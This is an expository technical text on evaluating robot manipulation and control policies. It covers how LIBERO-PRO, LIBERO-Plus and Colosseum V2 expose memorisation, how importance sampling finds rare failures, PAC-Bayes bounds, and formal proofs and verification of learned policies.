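Some changes alter part of what the policy has to do and leave the rest the same. If the camera moves, the arm should make the same movement, but the policy has to work out the target's position from a different picture. If the arm starts in a different pose, its destination stays the same but its path has to change.

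### LIBERO and LIBERO-PRO

LIBERO's standard test has four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) of ten tasks each, and a full evaluation runs each task 50 times, for 2,000 runs in total. The test tasks repeat the training tasks except for small shifts in where the objects start. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) reports that LIBERO places objects within regions 2 to 5 cm wide. A stored movement aimed at the middle of such a region is therefore never more than a few centimetres off.

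LIBERO-PRO, which Zhou and colleagues released in October 2025, takes these tasks and makes larger changes of five types:

- *Object*: the colour, texture or size of the objects.
- *Position*: where the objects start. The main version of this test rearranges them, for example by swapping two.
- *Wording*: a paraphrase of the instruction.
- *Task*: a different target object or goal, chosen from things that appear in training.
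- *Environment*: the surroundings in which the task takes place.

Zhou and colleagues ran three VLA policies, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, for 50 episodes per task. Success rates that had been above 90% on the standard test fell to zero or nearly zero when the positions or the task changed. The other three types of change reduced success less, though the effect varied between policies and suites. π0.5 did best under position changes, succeeding in 38% of episodes on the Goal suite, where OpenVLA and π0 scored 0%. π0.5 and π0 had differed little on the standard test.

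Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *APT* that changes in position and task are the two that make a replayed movement fail. The movement ends at the wrong object if two objects swap places, and it still fetches the old object if the instruction names a new one.

Zhou and colleagues also moved the target object by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the shift exceeded 0.2 units in the simulator, while π0.5 still succeeded in some runs up to about 0.4. In failed runs, the arm tended to head for the object's usual place. A success rate leaves out this evidence, though it comes from watching runs and not from a measurement such as the similarity score used in the cup experiment. Failures at the largest shifts are harder to interpret, because a large enough shift puts the object out of the arm's reach, where no policy can succeed.

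The most striking results came from one task, "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When Zhou and colleagues put a can of alphabet soup where the dressing had been, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the robot closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement as before.

These runs are good evidence that the policy was relying on the scene to determine what to do. Nobody has specified what a robot should do when told "xxx", and the training data contains no examples of stopping to ask, so these runs aren't task failures in the usual sense. The soup result is a clearer mistake. In another test, the robot had to put a bowl on the stove and then turn the stove on. It could do each of these alone, but it consistently failed to do one after the other.

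Some details of the released test files also affect the scores. Singh and Kanjilal note that LIBERO-PRO contains two position tests. One covers all 40 tasks and has no setting for the size of the change, and the other covers only the ten Object tasks. Only the 40-task test counts towards the public leaderboard, so two papers can report "position" results that aren't comparable. The environment change moves each task to a living-room table, but five of the Long tasks already take place there, so it doesn't change them.

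The task test rewrites both the instruction and the goal. If the evaluation code gives the policy the old instruction but the success check tests for the new goal, even a policy that follows instructions perfectly will score zero. Singh and Kanjilal therefore report task scores separately according to which instruction the policy received.

### What newer policies score on LIBERO-PRO

Position and task changes were still hard in 2026. The table shows the results Xu and colleagues report, averaged over the four suites. LangForce is a training method that ties a policy's actions more tightly to the instruction. APT, Xu and colleagues' own method, first trains the movement-producing part of the network without instructions, then adds language.

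| Policy | Positions changed | Task changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT | 27% | 28% |

π0.5 and LangForce have similar overall averages, 11% and 14%, but opposite weaknesses. π0.5 can sometimes find an object that has moved and almost never fetches a different one. LangForce more often fetches what the new instruction asks for, and copes worse when the instruction stays the same and the objects move. Xu and colleagues suggest that pushing a policy to use language can make it pay too little attention to what the cameras show.

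Including easier changes in the average makes a policy's score on altered tasks look much better. *HABILIS Brain 0* (September 2026) reports an average of 51% on LIBERO-PRO for a policy trained only on ordinary LIBERO tasks. The policy scored 93% with reworded instructions and 72% with altered objects, but 18% with changed positions and 21% with changed tasks.

### LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the other main extension of LIBERO, came out in the same month. It contains 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, which vary along seven dimensions: camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background, image noise and object layout. An evaluation normally runs each variant once.

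In a test of ten policies, the drop in success rate depended heavily on which feature of the task changed. OpenVLA-OFT, a successor to OpenVLA, scored 97.1% on the original tasks and 92.4% with new backgrounds, but 59.7% with new camera viewpoints and 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose. π0 fell from 94.2% on the original tasks to 15.8% with new viewpoints and 6.6% with new starting poses.

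The layout dimension contains one change of each kind described earlier. Adding unfamiliar objects to the table shouldn't affect what the robot does, and for five of the policies, including π0, it lowered success only slightly. Moving the target object should change the robot's movement, and success rates dropped sharply when the object was moved.

Newer policies do much better overall. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA policy called ABot-M0 on LIBERO, and the same network scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) and *Libra-VLA* (Wei, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) report similar gaps. The highest scores come from policies that were also trained on LIBERO-Plus data, including two compared in *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

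| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Trained on LIBERO-Plus data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ME-U0 | 99.0% | 82.5% | No |
| ABot-M0 | 96.75% | 80.0% | No |
| Libra-VLA | 97.2% | 79.5% | No |
| Libra-VLA, trained further | | 82.3% | Yes |
| SG-LL | | 86.2% | Yes |
| ACoT-VLA | | 88.0% | Yes |

These scores are far higher than those for changed positions and tasks on LIBERO-PRO, largely because most LIBERO-Plus variants don't require a different result. A policy that has learned one way to do each task and can recognise the scene under odd lighting will pass many of them. The same policy could therefore score 80% on LIBERO-Plus and 20% on LIBERO-PRO's position test.

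Versions of the same policy can also score differently. In the November study, the official version of π0.5 for LIBERO scored 84.45% on LIBERO-Plus. Wei and colleagues' own version scored 75.7%, even after training on LIBERO-Plus data.

A total can also combine opposite results. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 69.2% for a policy that had trained only on LIBERO, almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT's 69.6%:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | Leap-VLA |
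|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 56.4% | 77.2% |
| Robot's starting pose | 31.9% | 68.4% |
| Lighting | 88.7% | 53.5% |
| Background | 93.3% | 55.6% |
| All variants | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Someone comparing only the total scores would see no reason to prefer either policy, but OpenVLA-OFT would be the better choice for a room with large windows, and Leap-VLA would be better if the installer can't guarantee where the camera will be.

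Running two policies on the same variants makes small overall differences easier to detect. The comparison depends only on the variants where exactly one policy succeeds, so variants that both pass or both fail add no noise. In the November study, SG-LL beat the official π0.5 by 1.8 points, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 2.4.

### When a stable score is a bad sign

Morgan and colleagues' benchmark, Colosseum V2, which first appeared in May 2026, has 28 tasks and 19 kinds of change. They trained two policies, ACT and π0.5, on 100 unaltered demonstrations per task, then ran 200 episodes for each combination of task and change. Four of the changes affect only the instruction. The table gives the share of its normal success that each policy lost, with π0.5's figures for the two-armed tasks:

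| Instruction the policy receives | What the right rule would do | ACT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase | Complete the task as before | Almost no loss | 64% lost |
| None | Unclear | Almost no loss | 72% lost |
| One from a different task | Stop doing the original task | Almost no loss | 88% lost |
| Random English words | Unclear | Almost no loss | 91% lost |

The third row suggests that ACT's advantage over π0.5 in the first row does not come from understanding language better. The success check still looks for the original task, so a policy that followed the new instruction would score close to zero. ACT's score held steady, which means that it kept doing the original task. Morgan and colleagues think that ACT ignores its instructions, and it probably infers the task from the scene instead.

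π0.5's results are a mixture. A large loss is appropriate in the third row, but losing 64% of its success to a paraphrase is a real weakness.

Fei and colleagues found a similar result when they reworded OpenVLA-OFT's instructions and its score fell by only 16 points. The policy might have interpreted the new wording correctly, relied on a few keywords, or not used the instruction at all. Keywords were an unlikely explanation, because replacing an object's name with a description of it barely lowered the score. When they left the instruction blank, the score hardly changed on the Object suite and dropped sharply only on the Long suite. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object. For the Object suite at least, the best explanation is that the policy did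 not use the instruction.

A policy can also be stable because one of its cameras is little affected by the change. Several policies' success rates fell by only about ten points when the lighting changed. Fei and colleagues tested how much these policies relied on their cameras by replacing the images with black frames. With every camera blacked out, success fell almost to zero. With only the fixed camera blacked out and the one on the robot's wrist still working, three policies succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs. The wrist camera sees the object from close up, where a change in the room's lighting makes less difference. The success rate of OpenVLA, which has only the fixed camera, fell from 76.5% to 4.4% when the lighting changed.

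### Other reasons for a drop

When the success rate drops after a change, the policy may have memorised the original task, but the changed task may also be harder, or the policy may no longer be able to see what it needs. For example, LIBERO-Plus can move the camera up to twice as far away or swing it up to 75 degrees around the scene, which may make a small object difficult for any policy to locate.

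One way to find out whether the changed tasks can be solved is to train a policy on them, as was done in Amidar. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs from altered scenes. Its score with new camera viewpoints rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, so the images had contained enough information. Its score with new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, but SG-LL later succeeded on 77.5% of those variants. The retrained policy's failure was therefore weak evidence that the variants were too hard, as with the missing enemies in Amidar.

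Failures on noisy images are even harder to interpret, because a badly blurred picture may have lost the information the policy needs. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports that a policy's success fell to between 39% and 47% on the most severe versions of three types of noise. A policy that had learned the right rule might fail on those images too. If a person looking at the same images can't find the mug either, the failure is not evidence of memorisation.

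A policy sometimes gets the hard part of a task right, such as choosing the correct object, and fails at another part. APT scored lower than π0.5 on position changes in LIBERO-PRO's Goal suite. Xu and colleagues looked at the runs and found that APT usually went for the right object but didn't always avoid obstacles on the way.

*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) tests a policy on the standard LIBERO tasks. The policy is a language model that reasons in text before it acts. It scored 74.4% with a high reasoning setting and 21.9% with a low one. Even at the high setting, a third of its runs on the Long suite ended because it reached its text limit.

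Changing a feature can also make the task easier. In Colosseum V2, enlarging the object the robot handles left success rates the same or raised them, because a bigger object, such as a banana, is easier to scoop up. If a policy loses 10 percentage points because the banana looks unfamiliar and gains 10 because it is easier to scoop up, its success rate will not change.

The size of a drop depends on the policy's starting score. On Colosseum V2's unaltered two-armed tasks, ACT averaged 44.5% and π0.5 averaged 12.6%. A policy that starts at 12.6% can't lose more than 12.6 points, so it will look robust if the drop is measured in points, and perhaps fragile if it is measured as a share of the starting score. Morgan and colleagues excluded tasks with a starting score below 10% from their averages for each change, because small random differences would otherwise have a large effect.

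A test meant to change one feature may also change others. *SimpleMemVLA* points out that in the official LIBERO-Plus files, the instruction for a non-language variant ends with a tag taken from the file name, such as "table 1". A test of a new table texture therefore also gives the policy an odd instruction. *ELMO* (2026) removes these tags before testing, while *SimpleMemVLA* leaves them in, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. A policy trained on the tagged files could also learn to use the tag to identify what had changed.

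### Changes in combination

Changing one feature at a time makes the cause of a failure easier to find, but a real kitchen may have a new camera position and poor lighting at the same time. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with six types of change, singly and in pairs, running 2,000 trials of each.

Suppose the policy's success rate is $s_{00}$ with no change, $s_{10}$ with the first change only, $s_{01}$ with the second only and $s_{11}$ with both. If each change removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present, then

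$$s_{11} = \frac{s_{10}\, s_{01}}{s_{00}} .$$

In the single-change results, for example, OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% with no change, 59.7% with a new viewpoint and 76.7% with image noise. The formula predicts $0.597 \times 0.767 / 0.971$, or about 47%, for the two changes together. Fei and colleagues' measure of interaction was consistently negative, which means that the real figures were below such predictions and each change did more damage when another was present. A policy that passes every single-change test may therefore still fail when several changes occur at once, and there are too many combinations to test them all.

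### Training on the published changes

Once a set of changes is public, developers can train on it. LIBERO-Plus comes with its own training data, and further training on that data raised Libra-VLA's total from 79.5% to 82.3%. The gain was uneven:

| Change | Trained on LIBERO only | Trained on LIBERO-Plus data |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 68.9% | 94.5% |
| Image noise | 86.3% | 93.7% |
| Wording | 92.7% | 83.2% |
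| Robot's starting pose | 48.8% | 41.8% |

Training with many camera positions is a sensible way to help a robot cope with new ones, and the improvement is useful. But the second column no longer shows how the policy handles a type of change it hasn't trained on. Testing that would require a type of change left out of training. The drop in the last two rows also shows that training on a set of changes doesn't necessarily help with all of them.

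A policy can also become familiar with a test without any change to its network. In *Harness VLA* (2026), a software agent directs a VLA policy. Before the evaluation, the agent explores each altered LIBERO-Pro task from one starting arrangement and takes notes. It then uses those notes on ten other arrangements of the same task, and only these ten count towards the score. This is a reasonable way to run a robot that will do the same job every day, but the resulting scores shouldn't be compared with those of a policy tested on each altered task without prior exploration.

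### Scoring the grasp and the choice separately

A robot told to grasp an apple can fail by picking up an orange or by reaching for the apple and missing. A pass/fail score doesn't distinguish these errors. Emukpere and colleagues measured them separately in a February 2026 study. Their simulated table held an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a large marker, and the instruction named one to grasp. For each run, they recorded whether the robot ended up holding the right object, whether it grasped any object at some point, and whether the gripper finished within 5 cm of the right one.

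Another test varied how predictable the objects' positions were. At first, each object stayed within its own small region, roughly as in LIBERO. The regions then grew until any object could be anywhere in a 35 by 50 cm area. Unlike the tests above, this one retrained the policy at every level of variation, so the policy was always tested with the same amount of variation it had been trained on.

In a further test, they went back to small regions and let each object appear in three of the five regions during training. They then tested it in the other two. The policy had seen every object and every region, but not those pairings. These are the results for SmolVLA, in percent of 100 runs:

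| Where the objects were | Right object held | Any object grasped | Gripper near the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own region, 4 × 6 cm | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Own region, 8 × 12 cm | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| Own region, 12 × 16 cm | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| Anywhere | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Small regions, familiar pairings | 44 | 57 | 100 |
| Small regions, new pairings | 0 | 31 | 2 |

In the larger regions, the gripper nearly always finished near the right object but grasped something only about half the time. Most of those failures were missed grasps. With new pairings, the robot still grasped an object in 31% of runs but finished near the right one in only 2%, because it had learned where each object usually was and went there.

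Emukpere and colleagues conclude that these policies learn to grasp more reliably than they learn to choose the object named in the instruction. The results for new pairings support this well, but those for random placement support it less clearly because the robot rarely grasped anything. When only one object was on the table, so the robot had nothing to choose, success rose from 2% to 15%. Choosing was therefore part of the problem, but the robot still failed 85% of the time, so it also had trouble grasping.

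Counting any grasped object can also make the policy look better than it is, because a gripper moving across a crowded table sometimes grasps one by accident. With random placement, the robot grasped an object in 12% of runs when there were five on the table and in 4% when there were two.

Success rates stayed low when the number of randomly arranged demonstrations increased from 10,000 to 100,000. SmolVLA's went from 2% to 1% and π0.5's from 4% to 6%, differences too small to distinguish from chance in 100 runs.

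## Searching for failures and proving there are none

Random testing takes many trials to find a rare failure. Suppose a car company decides that one crash would outweigh the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is worth selling. An evaluator can do better than random testing by searching where failures are most likely, or by proving that there are none.

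### Choosing the risky starts

The car example comes from *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a study of simulated agents that almost never failed. One agent controlled a humanoid body that started in a random standing pose and had to stay upright. It fell in about one of every 110,000 random episodes. By the 3/n rule, an evaluator would need over 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall. The agent was trained on fewer episodes than that, so an evaluator could test it for as many episodes as it was trained on and still see no falls.

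To find falls sooner, Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict the risk $r(x)$ that the agent fails from a given start $x$. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide training data, but earlier, weaker versions had failed often. The network learned from records of their starts and outcomes. It also received the stage of training that each record came from, so that it could make predictions for the finished agent.

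The search then draws many random starts, which costs almost nothing, and uses the network to score each one. It runs the agent only from the start with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. The table gives the expected number of episodes before the first failure, as the median over five agents:

| | Random starts | Chosen starts |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid falls | 110,000 | 33 |
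| Simulated car hits a wall | 1,000 | 5 |

For the humanoid, using the predictor to choose starting states cut the expected time to find a failure from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Random testing could also have produced every chosen start, so the failures occurred within the task the agent was meant to handle.

The method assumes that old and new versions of the agent fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a case where the risk is the difficulty of the start multiplied by the agent's tendency to fail. Training reduces that tendency but doesn't change which starts are difficult. The predictor can then misjudge the finished agent's overall reliability and still rank the starts correctly, which is all the search needs. If the finished agent fails in a new way, the ranking may be useless.

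Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search, which reran the agent from the starts where it had failed during training. For the humanoid, this search typically took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. It found none for one of the five agents, although that agent still failed from other starts. The researchers point out that an agent can learn to handle the particular starts it failed on without losing the underlying weakness.

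### From failures to a failure rate

A search that finds a fall in 33 episodes doesn't show that the agent falls once in 33 episodes, because the evaluator picked difficult starts on purpose. *Importance sampling* corrects for this. Let $D(x)$ be the probability of drawing start $x$ in an ordinary random test and $q(x)$ the probability of drawing it in the chosen test. If $c_t$ is 1 when episode $t$ fails and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

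$$\hat f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{D(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, c_t .$$

As an invented example, suppose 1% of starts are awkward, and the agent fails from one in ten of these and never from the rest. Its true failure rate is 0.1%. An evaluator runs 1,000 episodes and draws half of them from the awkward starts:

$$\text{failures: } 500 \times 0.1 = 50, \qquad \text{weight of each: } 0.01/0.5 = 0.02,$$

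$$\hat f = 50 \times 0.02 / 1000 = 0.001 .$$

The evaluator samples awkward starts 50 times as often as they normally occur and weights each failure by 1/50 to compensate. The estimate is right on average and about as precise as one from 53,000 random episodes. With only 1,000 random episodes, the evaluator would see no failures 37% of the time.

The estimate is unbiased as long as $q$ gives every possible failure some chance of appearing, though a poor choice of $q$ makes it less precise. Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate is most precise when $q(x)$ is proportional to $D(x)\sqrt{r(x)}$, where $r$ is the true risk. If one start is 100 times as risky as another, the evaluator should therefore multiply its frequency under $D$ by a factor 10 times as large.

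Estimating the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time took 15,000 chosen episodes for the humanoid, compared with 510,000 random ones. For the car, it took 750 chosen episodes instead of 11,000 random ones. These reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate of the rate has to cover every common type of failure.

The weighted estimates also helped to choose between agents. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 saved versions of the humanoid agent, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank them against each other. The agent chosen using the weighted estimates was over three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

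The weights can also make the estimate unreliable. If one of the 500 ordinary starts in the example led to a failure, that failure would have a weight of 1.98, as much as 99 failures from awkward starts, and the estimated failure rate would triple. When a predictor badly underestimates how often some type of start leads to failure, most small tests find none of those failures and give an estimate that is too low, while an occasional test finds one and gives an estimate that is far too high.

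A common safeguard is to reserve a share $\lambda$ of the tests for ordinary random draws. No weight can then exceed $1/\lambda$, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ a failure counts at most ten times as much as it would in ordinary random testing. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to bound the failure probability of a control system, and *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses one to estimate how often language models make rare errors.

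### Searching and repairing

Recent work uses the same kind of search to improve policies as well as test them. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a robot policy's own rollouts to score how risky each situation was. They used the scores to choose situations for training a specialist policy. In most of their experiments, the robot then switched between the original policy and the specialist depending on the predicted risk.

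The score ranks situations but doesn't give an accurate probability of failure. This doesn't bias the evaluation, because the weights depend on how often the evaluator chose each situation, not on the score's accuracy. In simulation, the original policy for Go2, a four-legged robot, failed about 3.6 times in 10,000, compared with about 1.5 for the final combination of policies.

Their test on a real robot arm shows how much information unequal weights can cost. Over 50 attempts to pick up and place a banana, the estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% to 3.7%. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted trials that would be about as informative:

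$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_t w_t\right)^2}{\sum_t w_t^2} ,$$

where $w_t$ is the weight of trial $t$. Here it was only about 12, so the real improvement could be much larger or smaller. He, Tian and colleagues say themselves that the results are not a safety certification.

Repairs can also introduce new failures. On 1,000 episodes of the RoboTwin benchmark, the combined policy fixed 19 of the original policy's failures but failed in eight episodes where the original had succeeded. On LIBERO, the specialist alone had a failure rate of 2.13%, compared with 1.87% for the original policy. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the search after each repair and include situations that the policy used to handle well.

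Other searches suit other kinds of failure. *ROBOGATE* (2026) ran 20,000 simulated manipulation trials spread evenly over eight task settings, half with each of two robot arms. It then ran 10,000 more in the regions where the success rate was between 30% and 70%. This shows in detail where a policy starts to fail, which is useful when the policy fails often, as the policies on both arms did. But it counts any region with a success rate of at least 70% as safe, so it isn't designed to find a fall that happens once in 110,000 episodes.

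*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) considers failures that require both a rare input, with probability $\delta$, and a rare course of events after it, with probability $\varepsilon$. If both probabilities are 0.01, the failure happens on average once in 10,000 runs. Even an evaluator who has found inputs that can lead to the failure needs about 100 runs to see it. DiffTilt takes a generative model of inputs and runs and shifts it towards those with high danger scores. The paper's analysis shows that this makes failures more likely to appear if they tend to score higher than successful runs.

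In planning, a failed run may mean only that the instance has no solution, so the evaluator needs a way to check whether one exists. Bonet and Geffner's learning method runs the current policy on training instances and uses a conventional planner for this check. If the policy reaches a state where it permits no move, the planner supplies a good one. If the planner can't find a plan from the state the policy has reached, the method marks the last move as bad. It then learns a new policy that respects these corrections.

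Repairing counterexamples took Bonet and Geffner fewer than 50 rounds of learning in most of the domains they solved, but 309 for Sokoban with one stone on a 7-by-7 grid. The resulting Sokoban policy had 50 rules and solved all eight training puzzles, but they describe it as highly overfitted. Repeated repairs can therefore end in something close to memorisation.

### When a search finds nothing

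A search that finds no failures may only have been a poor search. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) re-examined MDPFuzz, a well-known tool that looks for faults in decision-making policies by repeatedly altering earlier test inputs. It found severe bugs in the original code and important differences between that code and the published algorithm. It also added a comparison with random testing, which any such tool should have to beat.

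A search that works properly can still miss failures. The predictor may rank them low, for example because the agent has developed a new way to fail, or the simulator may never generate them. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that conclusions from such searches depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions cover the real ones. Running the search on an earlier version of the policy with known failures only shows whether it can find those failures.

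The 3/n rule applies only to tests drawn at random from the task family, not to tests chosen by the search. If the evaluator set aside 1,000 of 10,000 tests as random draws and none of the 10,000 failed, the 1,000 alone rule out a failure rate above about 0.3%. The other 9,000 may be good evidence against the failures the search targeted, but using them to lower that 0.3% bound requires assumptions about where failures occur.

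### Bounding the average on new instances

*PAC-Bayes bounds* give an upper limit on a policy's average failure rate in new environments, using only its results in the training environments. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applied these bounds to simulated robots that avoided obstacles or grasped objects.

The method starts with a *prior* $P$, a probability distribution over policies that the designer fixes before looking at the training environments. Training on $N$ environments turns it into a new distribution $Q$, and the robot draws its policy from $Q$ at random. In a standard version of the bound, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the choice of training environments,

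$$\text{failure rate in new environments} \;\le\; \text{failure rate in training} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\alpha)}{2N}} .$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how far training moved the distribution away from the prior. Suppose the policy fails in 5% of 1,000 training environments, the divergence is 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.01. The bound on the failure rate in new environments is 14.7%. With 100,000 training environments, it would be 6.0%.

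Memorisation makes the divergence large. Suppose a policy stores the answers to 1,000 training mazes, each with a prize placed at random behind the left or right door. If the prior treats all $2^{1000}$ lists of answers as equally likely, settling on one of them gives a divergence of $1000 \ln 2$, or about 693. The bound is then 59%, even if the policy never fails in training. The policy would fail on about half of new mazes, so the bound should be high.

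A held-out test often gives a tighter result than a PAC-Bayes bound. If a policy failed in 5% of 1,000 fresh environments, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. But a PAC-Bayes bound doesn't need fresh environments, and training can minimise it directly, as Majumdar and colleagues did for neural networks.

Like a held-out test score, the guarantee covers only an average, and only for new environments from the same distribution as the training ones. The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) stresses that whether a guarantee is meaningful depends on the statistical properties of the process that generated the data.

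When the distribution shifts, the bound still holds for the old environments but no longer limits failures in the new ones. In the example with the 14.7% bound, suppose 30% of a robot's jobs are of a type that never appeared in training. The policy might fail at all of them, so its failure rate could be as high as $0.7 \times 14.7\% + 30\%$, or about 40%.

### Proving that a policy always reaches the goal

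The Blocksworld policy described earlier came with a proof that covers every tower. Francès and colleagues give a general way to construct such proofs for learned policies made of rules. The proof first shows that the policy is closed, meaning that it never runs out of moves before reaching the goal. It then shows that the policy is acyclic by identifying a quantity that falls with every permitted move and can't keep falling forever. In a domain without dead ends, these two properties are enough to prove that the policy solves every task.

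A single number that falls at every step is often hard to find, so Francès and colleagues use a list of numbers, which they compare the way a dictionary orders words. The first entry that differs determines which list is lower, even if later entries rise.

Their proof for Gripper, where a robot carries balls from room A to room B, shows how this works. Their method learned a four-rule policy from one instance with four balls. An empty-handed robot picks up a ball if it is in A and goes to A if it is in B. A robot holding a ball goes to B if it is in A and drops the ball if it is in B. With two balls, the list changes as follows:

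| Move | Balls in A | Balls held in A | Balls held in B | Robot in B (1 = yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up a ball | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Drop the ball | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up a ball | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Drop the ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is lower than the one before it. When the robot goes to B, for example, the last two numbers rise, but "balls held in A" falls, and it comes earlier in the list. The same comparison works for each of the four rules, however many balls there are, so the policy solves every instance.

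A person had to find that list. An algorithm called SIEVE can check automatically whether the form of a policy's rules prevents endless runs. It treats each feature only as true or false, or as zero or positive, and builds a graph with one node for every combination of these values. It then looks for cycles that the policy could follow forever. SIEVE can rule out a cycle that lowers a numerical feature without raising it, because such a cycle can't repeat forever.

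SIEVE takes $O(2^n)$ time for a policy with $n$ features, because the graph can have at most $2^n$ nodes. This maximum is four nodes for the two-feature Blocksworld policy, 32,768 for the 15-feature Sokoban policy, and over a billion for a policy with 30 features.

Bonet and Geffner avoid this work by building termination into the learning method, so any policy it produces must terminate. The method can use a feature if the rules only ever change it in one direction, or if they change it in only one direction while some already accepted feature stays fixed. In Gripper, the number of balls in room A never rises. While it stays fixed, the number of balls the robot holds can only fall, and while both stay fixed, the robot can change rooms at most once.

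Checking this condition takes time polynomial in the number of features and rules, though it rejects some policies that would terminate. It also covers only termination, which is one of the three properties of a correct policy. The overfitted Sokoban policy is guaranteed to stop on every puzzle, but it may stop without solving it.

*Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (Hofmann and Geffner, 2024) extends these methods to actions with uncertain outcomes. Hofmann and Geffner replace each uncertain action with one deterministic action for each possible outcome, and learn a policy for the simpler problem. They also learn conditions that describe dead ends, which the policy must avoid.

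The dead-end conditions are necessary because the simpler problem lets the policy choose the outcome of each action. Suppose a robot's only move from a ledge takes it either to the goal or off the edge. In the simpler problem, it can choose to reach the goal, but in the real one it might fall, so the ledge is already a dead end. Hofmann and Geffner proved that if the rules solve the simpler problem without risking a dead end, the policy reaches the goal with probability 1, provided each listed outcome always has a non-zero chance. They also proved several of their learned policies correct, though the learning method alone guarantees nothing beyond the training instances.

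### Where these proofs stop

A proof applies to a model of the task. The Gripper proof assumes that the robot never drops a ball on the way and that the ball positions in the model are correct. Hofmann and Geffner's approach can handle a slipping gripper, but only if someone has included slipping among the possible outcomes. If a real gripper can also jam and the model omits this, the robot may fail even though the theorem is true.

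The available features may also be unable to express the right rule. Bonet and Geffner tried their method on 34 planning domains and found policies that solved all the training instances in 20. Three of the other attempts ran out of time. In the remaining 11, the method encountered a necessary move that changed none of the available features, even though it had thousands to choose from in each domain and over 250,000 in one.

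Bonet and Geffner think that more complex features of the same kind wouldn't help in most of these cases, because the language for defining features can express only properties definable in a logic with two variables and counting. They point out that graph neural networks, which Rivlin and colleagues used for their planning policies, have the same limit. Switching to such a network would therefore make the policy harder to analyse without removing the limit.

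### What verifiers can prove about neural policies

Neural policies have no short list of rules to reason about, but software can prove some of their properties. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides the methods into those that check a single decision and those that follow the policy over time.

Verifying a single decision means proving that the network's output meets a condition for every input in a given set. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and its distance readings may be off by a limited amount. The verifier has to show that the network never chooses "forward" for readings within that range. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs, which sampling cannot do.

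For common types of network, finding an exact answer is NP-hard, and in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the network's size. Most practical tools therefore calculate ranges that always contain the true outputs but may be too wide. For example, if $x$ is between 0 and 1, combining separate ranges for $x$ and $-x$ puts $x - x$ between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Splitting the inputs into $x \le 0.5$ and $x \ge 0.5$ narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5.

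Calculating bounds and splitting the undecided cases is called *branch and bound*. Splitting the range of each of ten inputs in half gives 1,024 cases. Doing the same for 10,000 pixels would give $2^{10000}$ cases, so the verifier has to choose its splits carefully and may run out of time.

The benchmarks that Marzari and colleagues compare are small by the standards of current robot policies. They include aircraft collision avoidance, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft, all with fully connected networks. For one collision-avoidance network, an exact method took about an hour and three quarters to find all the inputs that led to an unsafe output. An approximate method found about 90% of them in 0.3 seconds. The approximate method is very useful for debugging, but it can't prove that a network is safe because it misses some unsafe inputs.

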